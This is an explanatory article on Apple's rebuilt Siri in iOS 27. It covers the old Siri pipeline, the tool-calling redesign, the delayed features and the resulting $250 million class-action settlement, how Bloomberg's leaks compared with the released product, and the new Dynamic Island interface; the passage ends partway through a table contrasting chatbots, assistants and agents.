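# Apple's chatbot-style Siri in iOS 27: what Bloomberg reported and what Apple released

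## Siri before 2026 and the delayed rebuild

Siri AI is the rebuilt version of Siri, the voice assistant Apple has shipped with the iPhone since 2011. In spring 2026 Bloomberg's Mark Gurman reported that Apple was turning Siri into a conversational assistant for iOS 27, the iPhone operating system due that autumn. He reported that it would take several requests at once, hold continuing conversations and glow in the Dynamic Island, the pill-shaped area around the front camera of recent iPhones. Apple (2026) announced Siri AI on 8 June, at the opening of its annual Worldwide Developers Conference (WWDC), where it previews new software, and promised a beta "later this year". The beta came out with iOS 27 on 14 September. Apple had first shown some of Siri AI's main features 27 months earlier, and had used them to advertise phones that did not have them.

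### How the old Siri worked

Before the rebuild, Siri was a chain of separate programs that each did one job and passed its output to the next.

Siri's first step was to detect the wake phrase, "Hey Siri". Apple's article on the detector described a very small speech recogniser that ran all the time on a low-power processor in the phone. It used a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training rather than hand-written rules, to score how closely the incoming sound matched those two words. If the score passed a threshold, the phone's main processor switched on and a larger network checked the same audio again. The recording then went to Apple's servers, which did most of the processing. There the main speech recogniser turned the audio into text, and if the text began with a similar phrase such as "Hey Seriously", the server cancelled the request. From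 iOS 15 onwards, some devices could do some of these steps offline, according to Devopedia, an encyclopedia for software developers.

Once it had text, the system had to work out what the user wanted. Assistants of this kind usually sort the sentence into one of a fixed list of "intents", such as setting an alarm, sending a message or paying someone. Each intent has "slots" for the details it needs, such as the time for an alarm or the amount and recipient for a payment. The software fills the slots with words from the sentence, asks the user for any required details that are missing, performs the one action attached to the intent, and speaks a short reply.

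In "Send 20 dollars to my wife", the intent is a payment, the amount is 20 dollars, and the recipient is whichever contact the user has marked as their wife. Siri can handle some variation in wording. Holloway's *Voice Assistants (Siri)* gives "Shoot 20 bucks to my wife" as a phrasing with the same result. Apple also kept improving the sorting step. RE•WORK, a company that runs AI conferences, described a move from hand-written rules to deep learning, which is training with many-layered neural networks. In 2018 Apple let users define their own commands, so "Turn the romantic mood on" could dim the lights and start music, but only after the user had defined what the phrase meant.

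A good classifier may still recognise a looser command, such as "Pay my wife back for the tickets she texted me about," as a payment. The sentence identifies the recipient, but the amount is in a text message, and no step in the chain looks for it. At best, the system can ask "How much?", which leaves the user to open Messages and find out. An even looser request, such as "Can you settle up with my wife for Saturday?", may match no intent at all. Better speech recognition would not have helped with either request, since the system could have every word right and still have no step that connects one app to another. Engineers could add an intent for repaying people from text messages, but users can phrase and combine requests in far more ways than anyone can list beforehand.

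### What a language model changes

A language model is a neural network trained to predict which words are likely to come next in a passage. A model trained on enough text can use that ability to answer questions, write, and follow instructions in wordings that no engineer anticipated. Training adjusts numbers called parameters, and people usually describe a model's size by how many it has, often billions. Larger models tend to be more capable but need more memory and computing power, which are scarce on a phone. The prompt is everything the model receives when someone uses it, including the user's request and anything the surrounding software adds, such as standing instructions or earlier messages.

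Such a model produces only text, so it needs tool calls to take actions such as moving money or setting an alarm. Developers give the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. When a request requires a tool, the model outputs a short structured instruction instead of a reply to the user. Ordinary software carries out the instruction, adds the result to the prompt, and runs the model again.

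With one tool that searches messages and another that sends payments, the model can handle the ticket request without anyone having to define "repay for tickets" as an intent. It first calls the search tool with "tickets" and the wife's name, which returns a message mentioning 64 dollars. It then calls the payment tool with that amount and the same contact, and the phone prompts the user to confirm.

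This approach can make errors harder to notice. When the old design could not fill a slot, Siri asked a question or gave up, so the failure was obvious. A language model can take the amount from the wrong message and produce a payment request that looks correct. A company that wants to put this on hundreds of millions of phones has to find out how often such errors happen across requests it cannot list in advance, which makes testing much harder than it was for a fixed list of intents.

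### Shown in 2024, postponed in 2025

Apple first promised to close this gap at WWDC in June 2024, as part of Apple Intelligence, its name for the generative AI features in its operating systems. According to the news site AppleInsider, the preview showed a Siri that could take actions inside apps and was aware of context. The iPhone 16 went on sale that September without the smarter Siri. *Delayed Siri Features Settlement* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Juli Clover of MacRumors, who recalls that Apple promoted it in ads and videos for the launch.

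Apple postponed the features indefinitely on 7 March 2025, according to MacTech (2026). It also withdrew the ads, which had been running for months. Later in March it moved responsibility for Siri from John Giannandrea, its head of AI, to Mike Rockwell, who had led work on the Vision Pro headset. There was no new Siri at that year's WWDC either, and Fortune's headline, *Apple admits it’s not ready to roll out Siri AI* (2025), was typical of the coverage.

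On 12 January 2026, Apple and Google announced in a joint statement that they would collaborate on the models behind the next Siri. Bloomberg Law's *Apple’s Latest Attempt to Launch New Siri Runs Into Snags* (2026), published on 11 February, cited people familiar with the matter who described problems in recent testing. Apple had planned to include the new capabilities in iOS 26.4, due in March, but was now working to spread them over later versions, with some possibly slipping to iOS 26.5 in May or to iOS 27 in September.

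The latest date that the February report gave for the delayed Siri features turned out to be right, although the report relied on anonymous sources and described a plan that was still changing. In a legal settlement signed on 5 May 2026, after the March update was due, Apple still described additional Siri features as something it expected to deliver. When Siri AI appeared in June, Fortune (2026) described its understanding of personal context and of what apps can do as fulfilling improvements promised in 2024.

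Rockwell gave Apple's explanation for the delay at a talk for journalists after the June 2026 keynote. Christoffel (2026), in *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*, and TechRadar's *‘We tore it to the ground’* both reported it. He said that in 2025 his team had a first version working that was "sort of incremental on top of the original Siri". The fuller quotation in Stuff, a gadget magazine, adds that this version "added tool calling". The team judged that the result fell short of what it wanted, so it chose its other design, which required much more extensive changes, and rebuilt Siri from the ground up.

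This is a plausible account of 2025. When a team adds a flexible component to a chain of fixed steps, the fixed steps tend to handle whatever they recognise first, and the team could reasonably decide that the two parts worked together too poorly. TechRadar's writer was more critical, suggesting that a company with Apple's talent and experience should have known from the start what a true AI assistant would need. The choice between designs does not explain the testing problems of early 2026, when the rebuild was presumably well under way. Rockwell also placed the working version in 2025, which leaves open whether anything close to the advertised Siri worked when the ads first ran in 2024, a question that buyers took to court.

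### The class action

Peter Landsheft sued Apple in federal court in Northern California on 19 March 2025, twelve days after the postponement. Seven similar cases joined his. The plaintiffs claimed that Apple had misled people into paying a price premium for their iPhones, according to The Daily Record's *Apple settles lawsuit over late Siri AI features for $250M* (2026). They therefore had to show only that the phones would have sold for less if buyers had known the new Siri was missing, not that the phones were worthless or broken.

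In a May 2026 court filing, the buyers' lawyers alleged that Apple had shown a fully working Siri in keynotes, press releases and commercials, including one with the actor Bella Ramsey, when the features did not yet exist (Clarkson, Hart, Thompson and colleagues, *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). They cited a Morgan Stanley survey in which prospective iPhone buyers wanted an upgraded Siri more than any other Apple Intelligence feature. They also cited a finding by the National Advertising Division, an advertising watchdog within the Better Business Bureau, that Apple's phrase "available now" gave the impression that the updated Siri was available at launch.

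In September 2025, Apple asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the plaintiffs had not properly shown that they relied on its claims about Siri. It also argued that the marketing was not misleading, since Apple had already delivered nearly two dozen Apple Intelligence features and had said from the outset that the features would arrive over time. The number of features delivered is a weak answer to people who wanted a particular missing feature. The point about timing is stronger, though the phrase "available now" conflicts with it. No judge decided the dispute, because the two sides reached a settlement in principle in December 2025, on their second day with a mediator, and signed the final agreement the following May.

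Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026), Apple pays $250 million and gets none of it back, however few people claim. Claims are open to US residents who bought one of these phones in the United States, other than for resale, between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025:

- any iPhone 16 model, including the 16e
- an iPhone 15 Pro or 15 Pro Max

That covers about 37 million phones. Claimants must confirm that they expected a Siri Apple Intelligence feature when they bought the phone and did not receive it. The presumed payment is $25 per phone. It falls if claims exceed the money available, and rises to at most $95 if there are few claims.

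How much each claimant gets depends on how many people file. The lawyers may ask for up to $70 million in fees, which, along with other costs, would leave roughly $174 million for buyers. *What is the Apple Siri settlement?* (Lake, 2026) cites a calculation by the newsletter TidBITS that payments would reach the $95 cap with about 1.8 million claims and drop to $25 with about 7 million, or 19% of eligible phones. If every eligible buyer filed, the payment would be less than $5 per phone.

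In November 2026 the buyers' lawyers told the court that early participation pointed to at least $61.06 per phone, the full amount their experts estimated that buyers had overpaid. By the same arithmetic, that implies fewer than 3 million claims. This would be a good outcome for the people who file, and better than the $25 that Tsai had called little consolation for someone who bought an $800 phone for features that never shipped. But for the class as a whole, an overpayment of $61.06 on 37 million phones comes to about $2.3 billion, roughly nine times what Apple is paying. Those are the plaintiffs' figures, and Apple never accepted them.

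Apple denies all wrongdoing and liability in the settlement agreement, and it told Reuters that it had settled "to resolve claims related to the availability of two additional features". The court made no finding on the merits.

Judge Noël Wise of the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave the class action settlement preliminary approval on 17 July 2026 (*Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). Five of the named plaintiffs had objected that the deal treated claims of very different value alike. Wise disagreed, reasoning that the enhanced Siri was worth the same on every eligible phone. She also thought payments were unlikely to reach the $95 cap, given how widely the administrator would notify buyers.

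As of early December 2026 the settlement is not final. Lake gives 21 December as the last day to file a claim, opt out or object, and 24 February 2027 for the final approval hearing. The July order had set that hearing for the following September. If the judge approves the settlement, buyers should get their money within about two months of it becoming final, which cannot happen while any appeal is pending. Every eligible phone is on Apple's list of devices that can run Siri AI, so buyers who kept their phones have received at least part of what the ads promised, in a free beta that arrived about a year and a half or more after they paid. The settlement does not cover the suits that Apple's shareholders brought over the same delay.

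## What Bloomberg reported and how much of it came true

Most of the detail published about the new Siri before June 2026 came from Gurman, and nearly all of it was leaks about Apple's plans from people he did not name. A leak can be accurate when published and still not match the product, because the company may change its plans.

How easily a leak can be proved wrong depends largely on its verb. "Apple is testing a new design" stays true even if Apple later drops the design. "Apple will release it in September" is wrong if Apple doesn't release it that month, and "Apple is considering it" fits any outcome. Gurman used all three kinds of wording, sometimes in the same article.

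### The reports from January to June

The series began on 21 January with Bloomberg's *Apple to Revamp Siri as Built-In Chatbot to Fend Off OpenAI* (2026). Gurman reported that Apple would replace the existing Siri interface on the iPhone, iPad and Mac with its first chatbot, code-named Campos, which users could speak or type to. Apple aimed to unveil it at WWDC in June and release it in September. Gurman cited unnamed people familiar with the plan, and an Apple spokesperson declined to comment, according to the full text in The Star's *Apple to revamp Siri as a built-in iPhone, Mac chatbot* (2026). The plan reversed Apple's public position. The previous June, its head of software, Craig Federighi, had said that Apple had never set out to release a chatbot and did not want people to have to leave for "some chat experience" to finish a task.

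The January report contained more about engineering and money than the later ones did:

- An interim update in iOS 26.4 would bring the features Apple had shown in 2024, using a Google-developed model with 1.2 trillion parameters. Campos would follow on a stronger custom model from Google's Gemini team.
- Apple was paying Google roughly $1 billion a year for the models.
- The two companies were discussing whether to run the chatbot on Google's servers, using Google's own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs).
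- Campos might let Apple drop Spotlight, the search function built into its devices.
- Apple was considering sharp limits on what the chatbot could remember about its users.
- Apple was testing the chatbot as a standalone app but did not plan to offer that version to customers.

*Gurman Scoops 'Campos', Apple's Codename for a Chatbot-Based Siri*, a post on the Apple blog Daring Fireball, welcomed the move to chatbots but was more guarded about the Google servers: "A policy shift indeed, if that comes to pass."

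On 24 March Gurman reported that Apple was testing a standalone Siri app for iOS 27 after all. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Siri Overhaul* describes an app with searchable past conversations and chat bubbles like those in Messages. Apple might also add an "Ask Siri" button to the menus of other apps and a "Write with Siri" option to the keyboard. Gurman's report also placed Siri in the Dynamic Island, but only as "one new design in testing", as quoted in AppleWorld.Today's *Apple purportedly plans a standalone Siri app for iOS 27* (2026). iClarified's *Apple to Launch Standalone Siri App and Chatbot Experience in iOS 27* (2026) gives the code name as Campo, slightly different from the one reported earlier.

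Two days later, Bloomberg's *Apple to Open Siri to Rival AI Assistants in Strategy Shift* (2026) reported that Apple planned to let Siri pass questions to competing AI services, as it already could with ChatGPT. Reuters, relaying the story, named Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. According to MacRumors' *Apple Plans to Let Rival AI Chatbots Integrate With Siri* (2026), users would need to install the rival's app.

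On 31 March, Bloomberg reported that Apple was testing a Siri feature for compound requests, meaning prompts that ask for two or more separate things. Reuters' *Apple tests Siri feature that handles multiple commands at once* (2026) also described it as a test. The headline of MacRumors' *iOS 27 Siri Update Will Let Users Make Multiple Requests at Once* presented the feature as certain, although the article itself said "may be able to". Its example was asking Siri, in one request, to get directions to a place and message them to someone.

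In his 19 April newsletter, Gurman wrote that Apple's artwork for WWDC offered "a glimpse of the revamped Siri interface", according to MacRumors' *WWDC 2026 Graphic Teases Major iOS 27 Feature* (2026). The artwork had a glow like the one he expected around Siri's prompt in the Dynamic Island. 9to5Mac (2026) added that the designs could still change by June.

The account of the new Siri that circulated after that weekend combined the newsletter with the report of 31 March. *Apple WWDC Teaser Points to Major Siri Redesign for iOS 27*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, puts the glowing prompt and "multi‑step requests in one command" in the same short overview. Longport's *Apple AI major update?* credits both to Gurman's comments on the artwork. He may well have repeated the claim about multi‑step requests in passing, but the reporting behind it was 19 days old by then, and a glowing "26"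 on a poster is no evidence of how many commands an assistant can handle. A reader of the combined account could easily take the artwork as Apple's own hint at both features.

From late April the reports came faster and dealt mostly with what users would see and choose. Gurman's *Apple Plans a Siri Camera Mode and Upgraded Visual AI* (2026) described a Siri mode in the Camera app that could scan nutrition labels and capture contact details. On 5 May Bloomberg's *Apple to Let Users Choose Rival AI Models Across iOS 27 Features* (2026) reported that the plan for outside services would also cover tools that write text and make images. The 12 May report described the chat interface. According to the summary in MacRumors' *iOS 27 Getting Major Siri Redesign With Chat Interface and Dedicated App*, a swipe down from the top centre of the screen would open a "Search or Ask" bar, answers would appear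 on a transparent card, and a swipe on the card would open a conversation. A few days later, according to 9to5Mac's *Standalone Siri app to offer auto-deleting chat history, launch with beta label* (2026), Gurman added that users could have their chats deleted automatically and that he expected a beta label even at the public launch.

On 28 May, eleven days before the keynote, Bloomberg published its own illustrations of the Siri overhaul, rather than screenshots. The sourcing was stronger than before: Bloomberg's *Apple's iOS 27 Siri Overhaul and AI Features Previewed in Images* (2026) cites information Bloomberg had viewed as well as unnamed people. Gurman still warned that Apple "often tests multiple designs of features internally" and that the final version could differ, according to Engadget's *Here's what Apple's Siri overhaul for iOS 27 could look like*.

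His last preview, on 5 June, raised the possibility of a waitlist.

### The claims against the product

The table compares twelve of these claims with Apple's announcement of Siri AI on 8 June. For claims about timing or access, it also uses the software Apple released. "Changed" means that Apple did something different from what the claim suggested, even if the claim was accurate when Gurman made it. "Not shown" means only that Apple did not mention the feature in that announcement.

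| Claim | First reported | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Apple unveils a chatbot Siri in June and releases it in September | 21 January | Confirmed: 8 June and 14 September |
| A smaller Siri update comes first, in iOS 26.4 | 21 January | Changed: iOS 26.4 came without it |
| Customers get no standalone Siri app | 21 January | Changed: Apple released one |
| Siri may replace Spotlight | 21 January | Changed: Apple built Siri AI into Spotlight on iPad and Mac |
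| Google's TPUs may run the chatbot | 21 January | Changed: Apple chose NVIDIA chips in Google's cloud |
| Google's Gemini team develops the model | 21 January | Changed: Apple describes its own models, built with Google |
| Siri appears in the Dynamic Island | 24 March | Confirmed |
| Menus offer a way to ask Siri about an item | 24 March | Confirmed: users can control-click images, files or text |
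| Rival assistants can plug into Siri | 26 March | Not shown: Apple named none |
| Siri takes several requests in one query | 31 March | Not shown as a feature in its own right |
| The Camera app gets a Siri mode | Late April | Confirmed |
| Siri launches as a beta, possibly with a waitlist | May and June | Confirmed on both counts |

Bloomberg corrected two of the January claims itself. In February it reported the testing problems that threatened the iOS 26.4 update, and *iOS 27*, from the German technology site heise, noted the following month that Apple had not managed to include the new Siri in that version. Gurman reversed the claim about the app in March, nine weeks after making it. MacRumors wrote that "it appears plans have changed" and added that a chatbot with no place to keep its conversations would have been confusing anyway. One reader replied that either plans had changed or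 Gurman was "wrong. Again", and chose the latter. The January report gives some support to the first explanation. Gurman had already reported that the app existed inside Apple, so only his account of Apple's decision about releasing it did not hold, and companies do revise such decisions.

The reports were partly right about Spotlight. In January he wrote only that Apple "may" be able to drop it, but by March MacRumors was reporting that Siri would replace Spotlight search. The two did merge, but on the iPad and Mac, at least, Apple kept Spotlight's name and function and put Siri AI inside it. Apple also uses Spotlight's index of what is on a device to find the personal information that Siri AI draws on.

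As a forecast, the TPU claim was half right. Apple says it worked with Google and NVIDIA to run its most capable model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, on NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs) in Google's cloud. So some Siri requests go to Google's data centres, which was the surprising part of the January report. But Apple's other server models run on its own chips, and Apple mentions TPUs only as hardware for training. Apple and Google may have discussed running the chatbot on TPUs and then settled on something else, or a source may have confused training a model with running it. Apple has published nothing that shows which explanation is right.

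The claim that Google's Gemini team developed the model is harder to score, because the dispute is partly about what counts as developing a model. Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, said in June that Apple's models were trained on proprietary data and "refined using outputs from Gemini frontier models", according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and it relies on Google much less than adopting a model Google built would. But Apple has an obvious interest in calling the models its own. Before the keynote, MacRumors' *What to Expect From WWDC 2026* (2026) noted that Apple and Google had said the next Apple models would be based on Gemini. Bloomberg's description was therefore close to the companies' own, and Apple's wording changed the most between January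 and June. The accounts of the model's quality agree fairly well. Gurman had called the planned model comparable to Gemini 3, and Subramanya called Cloud Pro "similar to Gemini frontier models".

Apple did not show two of the features in the table at its June announcement, and someone who reads only that announcement is most likely to be misled about these two. Apple did not mention Gemini, Claude or ChatGPT there, even though Siri could already pass questions to ChatGPT. Its closest example of a compound request was "editing and sharing a set of photos", which takes two actions. But Apple gave this as an example of working across apps, and a user could also ask for the two steps one after the other.

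The product differed from the leak in some minor details. MacRumors' list had bill-splitting under the Wallet app, but Apple put it in the Camera app's Siri mode. Gurman had reported that this mode would scan nutrition labels, while Apple advertised nutritional insights about a plate of food.

### The beta label and the waitlist

Gurman reported as fact that Apple was calling the new Siri a "beta" and a "preview" internally. *You might have to join a waitlist to try new Siri features* (Miller, 2026) quotes him inferring from this that Apple might not market it as finished software. He raised a waitlist only as a possibility. MacRumors' *iOS 27* (2026) notes that the original Siri had carried a beta label for two years after 2011 and that Apple had used a waitlist for Apple Intelligence in 2024. Given the 2024 precedent, someone without a source inside Apple could also have guessed that there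 might be a waitlist.

Gurman was right about both the beta label and the waitlist. Apple used the word "beta" in its announcement, and the first test version of iOS 27, released to developers the same day, had a waitlist, according to MacRumors' *How to Get iOS 27's New Siri AI* (2026). Gurman had written of a waitlist for certain features, but the restriction was broader. Developers in the queue kept a Siri almost identical to the one in iOS 26, according to iDrop News' *When Will iOS 27's New Siri AI Features Arrive?*.

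The public also had to join a waitlist for Siri AI. Gizmodo's *Here's When You Can Finally Download iOS 27 and Siri AI* confirmed before the release that the assistant would come out as a beta, in English only at first. AppleInsider's *How to join the Siri AI waitlist in iOS 27* (2026) reported that the waitlist was in place on 14 September, and Wankhede (2026), in *Why is there a waitlist for Siri AI in iOS 27?*, wrote that it was still slowing the rollout a week later. On 6 November, Chawake (2026) reported in *iPhone users no longer have to wait in line for Siri AI* that Apple had dropped the waitlist, so owners of eligible iPhones could download the assistant immediately.

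### How much the record proves

Of the twelve claims in the table, five held up, five changed, and two described things Apple did not show. These counts don't measure Bloomberg's overall accuracy, because the table deliberately includes the known misses and leaves out many small details that were right. All five claims that changed come from the January report, published 138 days before the keynote, and none from March or later. Apple had more time to change its plans after the January report than after the later ones. The January claims were also about hosting, models and release strategy, which a company can keep renegotiating after it has settled how a menu looks.

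Some of Bloomberg's correct claims are better evidence of good sources than others. Apple previews its software every June and usually releases it in September, so getting those months right shows little about the quality of a source. Reporting that Siri would use personal data and see the screen also shows little, because Apple had publicly promised both in 2024. But Gurman reported weeks ahead that a downward swipe from the Dynamic Island would start a conversation and that the Camera app would have a Siri mode. These details are specific, and Apple could have designed the product in many other ways, so they are good evidence that he had sources who had seen the software or documents about it.

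The number of outlets that carried a claim adds almost no evidence for it. Reuters, MacRumors, 9to5Mac and Engadget were all repeating Bloomberg's reporting, and said so. Ten articles in April about compound requests all repeated one report based on unnamed sources.

Gurman's misses are hard to judge because Apple does not publish the plans it discards. If he reports a design and Apple releases something else, outsiders cannot tell whether Apple dropped a real design or his source was mistaken. "Plans changed" can excuse any failed claim, so a reporter who is credited for his hits will look more accurate than he should. Gurman's warnings that designs could change were fair to his readers, but they have the same effect. Some claims may never be confirmed or refuted, such as the $1 billion a year figure, the code name, or the January report that Apple had tried the chatbot with Chinese AI models.

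Discarded plans occasionally come to light. Rockwell's team, for example, abandoned a working version of Siri, which shows that Apple does throw away working designs at a late stage. That makes "plans changed" a believable explanation for the missing app in January, but not necessarily the right one, and an Apple executive has little reason ever to say whether it is.

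## The Dynamic Island interface and the hint in Apple's WWDC artwork

Readers had to take most of Gurman's claims on trust because they could not see his sources or the software. But Apple had published the WWDC artwork, so anyone could look at it and judge whether it was a hint.

### The glowing "26"

Greg Joswiak, Apple's head of marketing, shared the artwork as a short video in late March 2026. Gotechtor's *Apple’s WWDC Logo Has a Hidden Detail* describes stylised lettering that spelled "WWDC 26" on a black background, with the "26" lit up.

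In the 19 April newsletter that linked the artwork to Siri, Gurman described the design "currently being tested within the company", as quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple has already teased Siri’s new design coming in iOS 27* (2026). When a user invoked Siri, the Dynamic Island would expand to show the words "Search or Ask" and a glowing cursor, which he compared to the lighting on the "26". He also described a "thin glow" around the edges of the island and in the search bar of the planned Siri app, according to MacRumors. The glow stood out most in dark mode, which 9to5Mac gave as the reason for the black artwork. AppleInsider was more guarded, writing that Gurman had "seized upon" the logo.

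Apple put a new logo on its WWDC website, showing the white bird of its programming language, Swift, on a black background with soft highlights in pink, dark blue, purple and orange. In May, Gurman reported that Siri's animations and text fields would use the same colours and that the version Apple was testing had no light mode, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Siri Redesign Will Use Dark Color Scheme* (2026).

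Apple continued the theme in its slogans for the event, starting with "Coming bright up" and switching to "All systems glow" a week before the keynote. MacRumors' *Apple Teases Next Week's WWDC 2026 Event* (2026) interpreted both as hints at the new Siri. The connection was easy to make by then, because Bloomberg had published its illustrations of the interface four days earlier.

### What a teaser can prove

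Inferring the interface's design from the artwork means assuming that Apple meant the glow as a hint, that the hint was about Siri, and that the finished interface would look like the glow.

Apple almost certainly chose the glow on purpose, given that it used light in the logo and in two slogans, but it may have done so just because the effect looks good. Apple promoted WWDC 2021 with cartoon faces peering at a MacBook, all wearing glasses that reflected the screen. TechRadar's *iOS 15 could get upstaged by Apple Glass at WWDC 2021* suggested that Apple might be about to introduce its long-rumoured glasses, and said that the slogan, "Glow and Behold", also seemed to be about vision. Gruber (2021), who writes the blog Daring Fireball, thought the reflections were more likely just part of the art direction, though he was sure Apple knew that people would read something into them. Apple announced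 no glasses that year. In November 2026 Gurman expected it to unveil its first pair at WWDC 2027, according to a news summary in MacRumors' *Siri*.

The connection with Siri is plausible, but it is weak evidence of a redesign because Siri already glowed. Since iOS 18, a rainbow of light had run around the edge of the screen when a user called Siri on a phone with Apple Intelligence. MacRumors noted that the colours of the May logo resembled this animation. Its readers also suggested other meanings for "All systems glow". One expected AI in every part of iOS, and another hoped that Apple would bring back the glowing logo on its computers.

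Apple published the artwork in March, almost six months before the software's public release, so even a deliberate hint about Siri could only have shown what Apple was planning at the time.

A calculation with assumed numbers illustrates how strong the artwork is as evidence. Suppose that, before anyone saw the artwork, there was a 20% chance that Apple would release a glowing Siri interface. Suppose also that Apple would choose glowing artwork 30% of the time if it was planning such an interface, and 15% of the time if it wasn't, since glowing logos are common in technology marketing. Seeing the artwork then raises the chance from 20% to 33%. Without the artwork, a description of the interface from a reporter with good sources would raise the chance from 20% to 71%, if such a report is ten times as likely when the plan is real as when it isn't. With other numbers, the report is still stronger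 evidence as long as Apple often has other reasons to use a glow and the reporter is seldom wrong.

The artwork is even weaker evidence for the details. Apple could have drawn the same "26" whether the prompt was in the Dynamic Island or at the bottom of the screen, and whether its text was "Search or Ask" or something else. Gurman must have got the position and the wording from his sources. His description supports this, since he set out a design Apple was testing and then said it looked like the logo.

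In both 2021 and 2025, people matched Apple's WWDC artwork to an existing rumour, but the artwork didn't help anyone tell whether the rumour was right. Nothing came of the 2021 rumour. In 2025, Apple began with a glass-like rainbow and, a week before the keynote, replaced it with a glass-like Apple logo and the slogan "Sleek peek". MacRumors' *Apple Shares New 'Sleek Peek' Teaser Ahead of WWDC 2025 Next Week* (2025) connected the artwork to a glass-like redesign because one was already rumoured. At the event, Apple did announce Liquid Glass, a new software design with translucent menus and buttons, as Value the Markets' *Apple unveils iOS 26 and a new 'liquid glass' design* reported.

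Gurman has pointed to other Apple posters that hinted at new features, including 5G iPhones, satellite connections and Apple Intelligence, according to Longport. These are all cases where the hint came true, so estimating how often that happens would also require counting the posters that people misread and the ones that hinted at nothing.

The interface Apple released fits this view of where Gurman's information came from. Siri did move into the Dynamic Island, and the prompt is "Search or Ask". Nobody could have got either detail from the artwork. Only the glow could have come from the artwork, and it is the least clear match. IDC (2026), a market research firm, describes a "glowing search state" and calls "All systems glow" a tease. MacRumors' *Hands-On With iOS 27's Siri AI* (2026) instead describes a glassy bubble with bright colours, which sounds closer to Liquid Glass than to a thin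 glow on black.

### From a swipe to a conversation

An iPhone user can call Siri AI by voice, with a button or with a swipe. According to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, the assistant answers out loud when the user says "Siri" or "Hey Siri". When the user holds down the side button, it answers out loud unless the phone is in Silent mode. There are also shortcuts for asking about a particular item, such as touching and holding a photo or file and choosing "Ask Siri".

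A new gesture, swiping down from the Dynamic Island, opens the "Search or Ask" field, where the user can type or speak. The field merges Siri with Spotlight, so the user can search for an app or a file, or ask Siri a question, in the same place.

The merger also makes search easier to reach. The usual way to open Spotlight was to swipe down in the middle of the Home Screen, which meant leaving the current app first. The new swipe works inside any app. Jain writes in *iOS 27 Added One Gesture to the Dynamic Island* that this small change helped persuade a user who had left for Android to stay with the iPhone. The Home Screen swipe still works, and on supported devices it now leads to Siri AI too, according to Apple's *Use Spotlight Search on your iPhone, iPad or iPod touch*.

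Suppose someone swipes down and asks about the weather:

1. An animation plays in the island while Siri works on the request.
2. The bubble expands into a short answer, in this case with a card that shows the current forecast.
3. If the user swipes down on the answer, a text bar appears for a follow-up question. A "+" button next to it adds images or documents.
4. The user can carry on by typing or speaking, or tap a pair of arrows in the corner to open the conversation in the Siri app.

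The first three steps come from MacRumors' guide, and iPhone Life's *Start Typing to Siri Right from Your Home Screen* describes the move to the app. Someone who only wants the forecast can stop after the second step without seeing anything that looks like a chatbot. One more downward swipe opens the conversation, so the user doesn't have to decide at the start whether a question is quick or long. This is a sensible way to add a chatbot to a phone that many people use for timers and weather, though it depends on people discovering that they can swipe on an answer.

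### What the swipe displaced

Since iOS 5 in 2011, swiping down from the top centre of the iPhone's screen had opened Notification Center. Once a user turns on Siri AI, that swipe opens "Search or Ask" instead, and notifications open only from the top-left corner. Cult of Mac's *iOS 27 just broke your oldest iPhone habit* complained that the change "doesn't even ask nicely first".

Control Center, the panel of quick settings, opens from the top right, so three gestures now start from one short edge. According to PhoneArena, the first test version gave most of the edge to Siri, and the second gave notifications and Control Center roughly equal zones on either side. Engadget's *iOS 27 preview* called the new swipe "a tidy piece of UI design" but found it a bit cramped. In PhoneArena's poll, 8 of 13 voters wanted the old notification swipe back, but that sample is too small to show what iPhone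 users in general think.

The merger with Spotlight has annoyed people less than the loss of the notification swipe. People who use Spotlight to launch apps are the most likely to mind, because they have no question to ask and may not want an assistant in the way. The reviewer in iDrop News' *Siri Finally Grows Up* often launches apps by typing their names. He discovered he had reached the front of the waitlist when he swiped down for Spotlight and got Siri's new interface. He was more surprised than annoyed, and his review is otherwise enthusiastic. Digital Trends' *3 Siri AI features that have genuinely improved my day-to-day life*, by a writer who counts Spotlight among his favourite iPhone features, puts better search first among the improvements.

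Anyone who wants plain Spotlight can switch back to the old Siri, which Apple now calls Siri Classic, in Settings. That should also bring back the old notification swipe, since the gesture changes only when someone turns on Siri AI. Switching back means losing the new assistant altogether.

### Phones without the new Siri, and devices without an island

The iPhone 14 Pro, 14 Pro Max, 15 and 15 Plus have a Dynamic Island that can expand, but they can't run Siri AI because they don't support Apple Intelligence. Owners of these four phones can install iOS 27, but they keep the old Siri. The island first appeared on the 14 Pro models, while Apple lists only the 15 Pro, the 15 Pro Max and models from the iPhone 16 onwards as able to run Siri AI. The iPhone 16e runs Siri AI but has a notch instead of an island. Its owners can reach the assistant with the Home Screen swipe.

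iPads and Macs have no island either, so Apple put Siri AI in Spotlight there. On a Mac, pressing Command and the space bar, long the shortcut for Spotlight, opens "Search or Ask". On an iPad, users can also hold down the top button. Apple Watch users can start a conversation from the wrist, and the Smart Stack, the watch's scrolling set of widgets, may offer to continue a recent one. On the Vision Pro headset, Apple shows Siri as a three-dimensional object that users can place anywhere in the space around them. They call it by looking at it and starting to speak.

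## Chatbot, assistant or agent

A downward swipe turns a short answer from Siri AI into a conversation, so it can look like two different kinds of program. In January, Bloomberg described the plan as Apple's first chatbot. Apple called the result an assistant when it announced it in June, and in November Gurman reported that Apple wanted to make it more like an agent.

A chatbot is a program used mainly for open-ended conversation, by text or voice, usually with a saved history. An assistant carries out requests on a device, such as setting an alarm or sending a message. An agent works toward a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions.

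### Telling them apart

Chatbots, assistants and agents differ in what the user wants from them and who chooses the steps. With a chatbot, the user wants an answer and guides the conversation by asking further questions. With an assistant, the user requests a specific action. With an agent, the user sets a goal and lets the program choose the steps.

| Request | What the user wants | Who chooses the steps | Kind of use |
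|---|---|---|---|
| Set a timer for ten minutes | An action | The user, who names the only step | Assistant |
| Ask when the next solar eclipse is, then whether it will be visible from home | Answers | The user, one question at a time | Chatbot |
| Brainstorm what to bring to a potluck, then save a recipe | Ideas, then an action | The user, who decides when to stop talking and save | Chatbot, then assistant |
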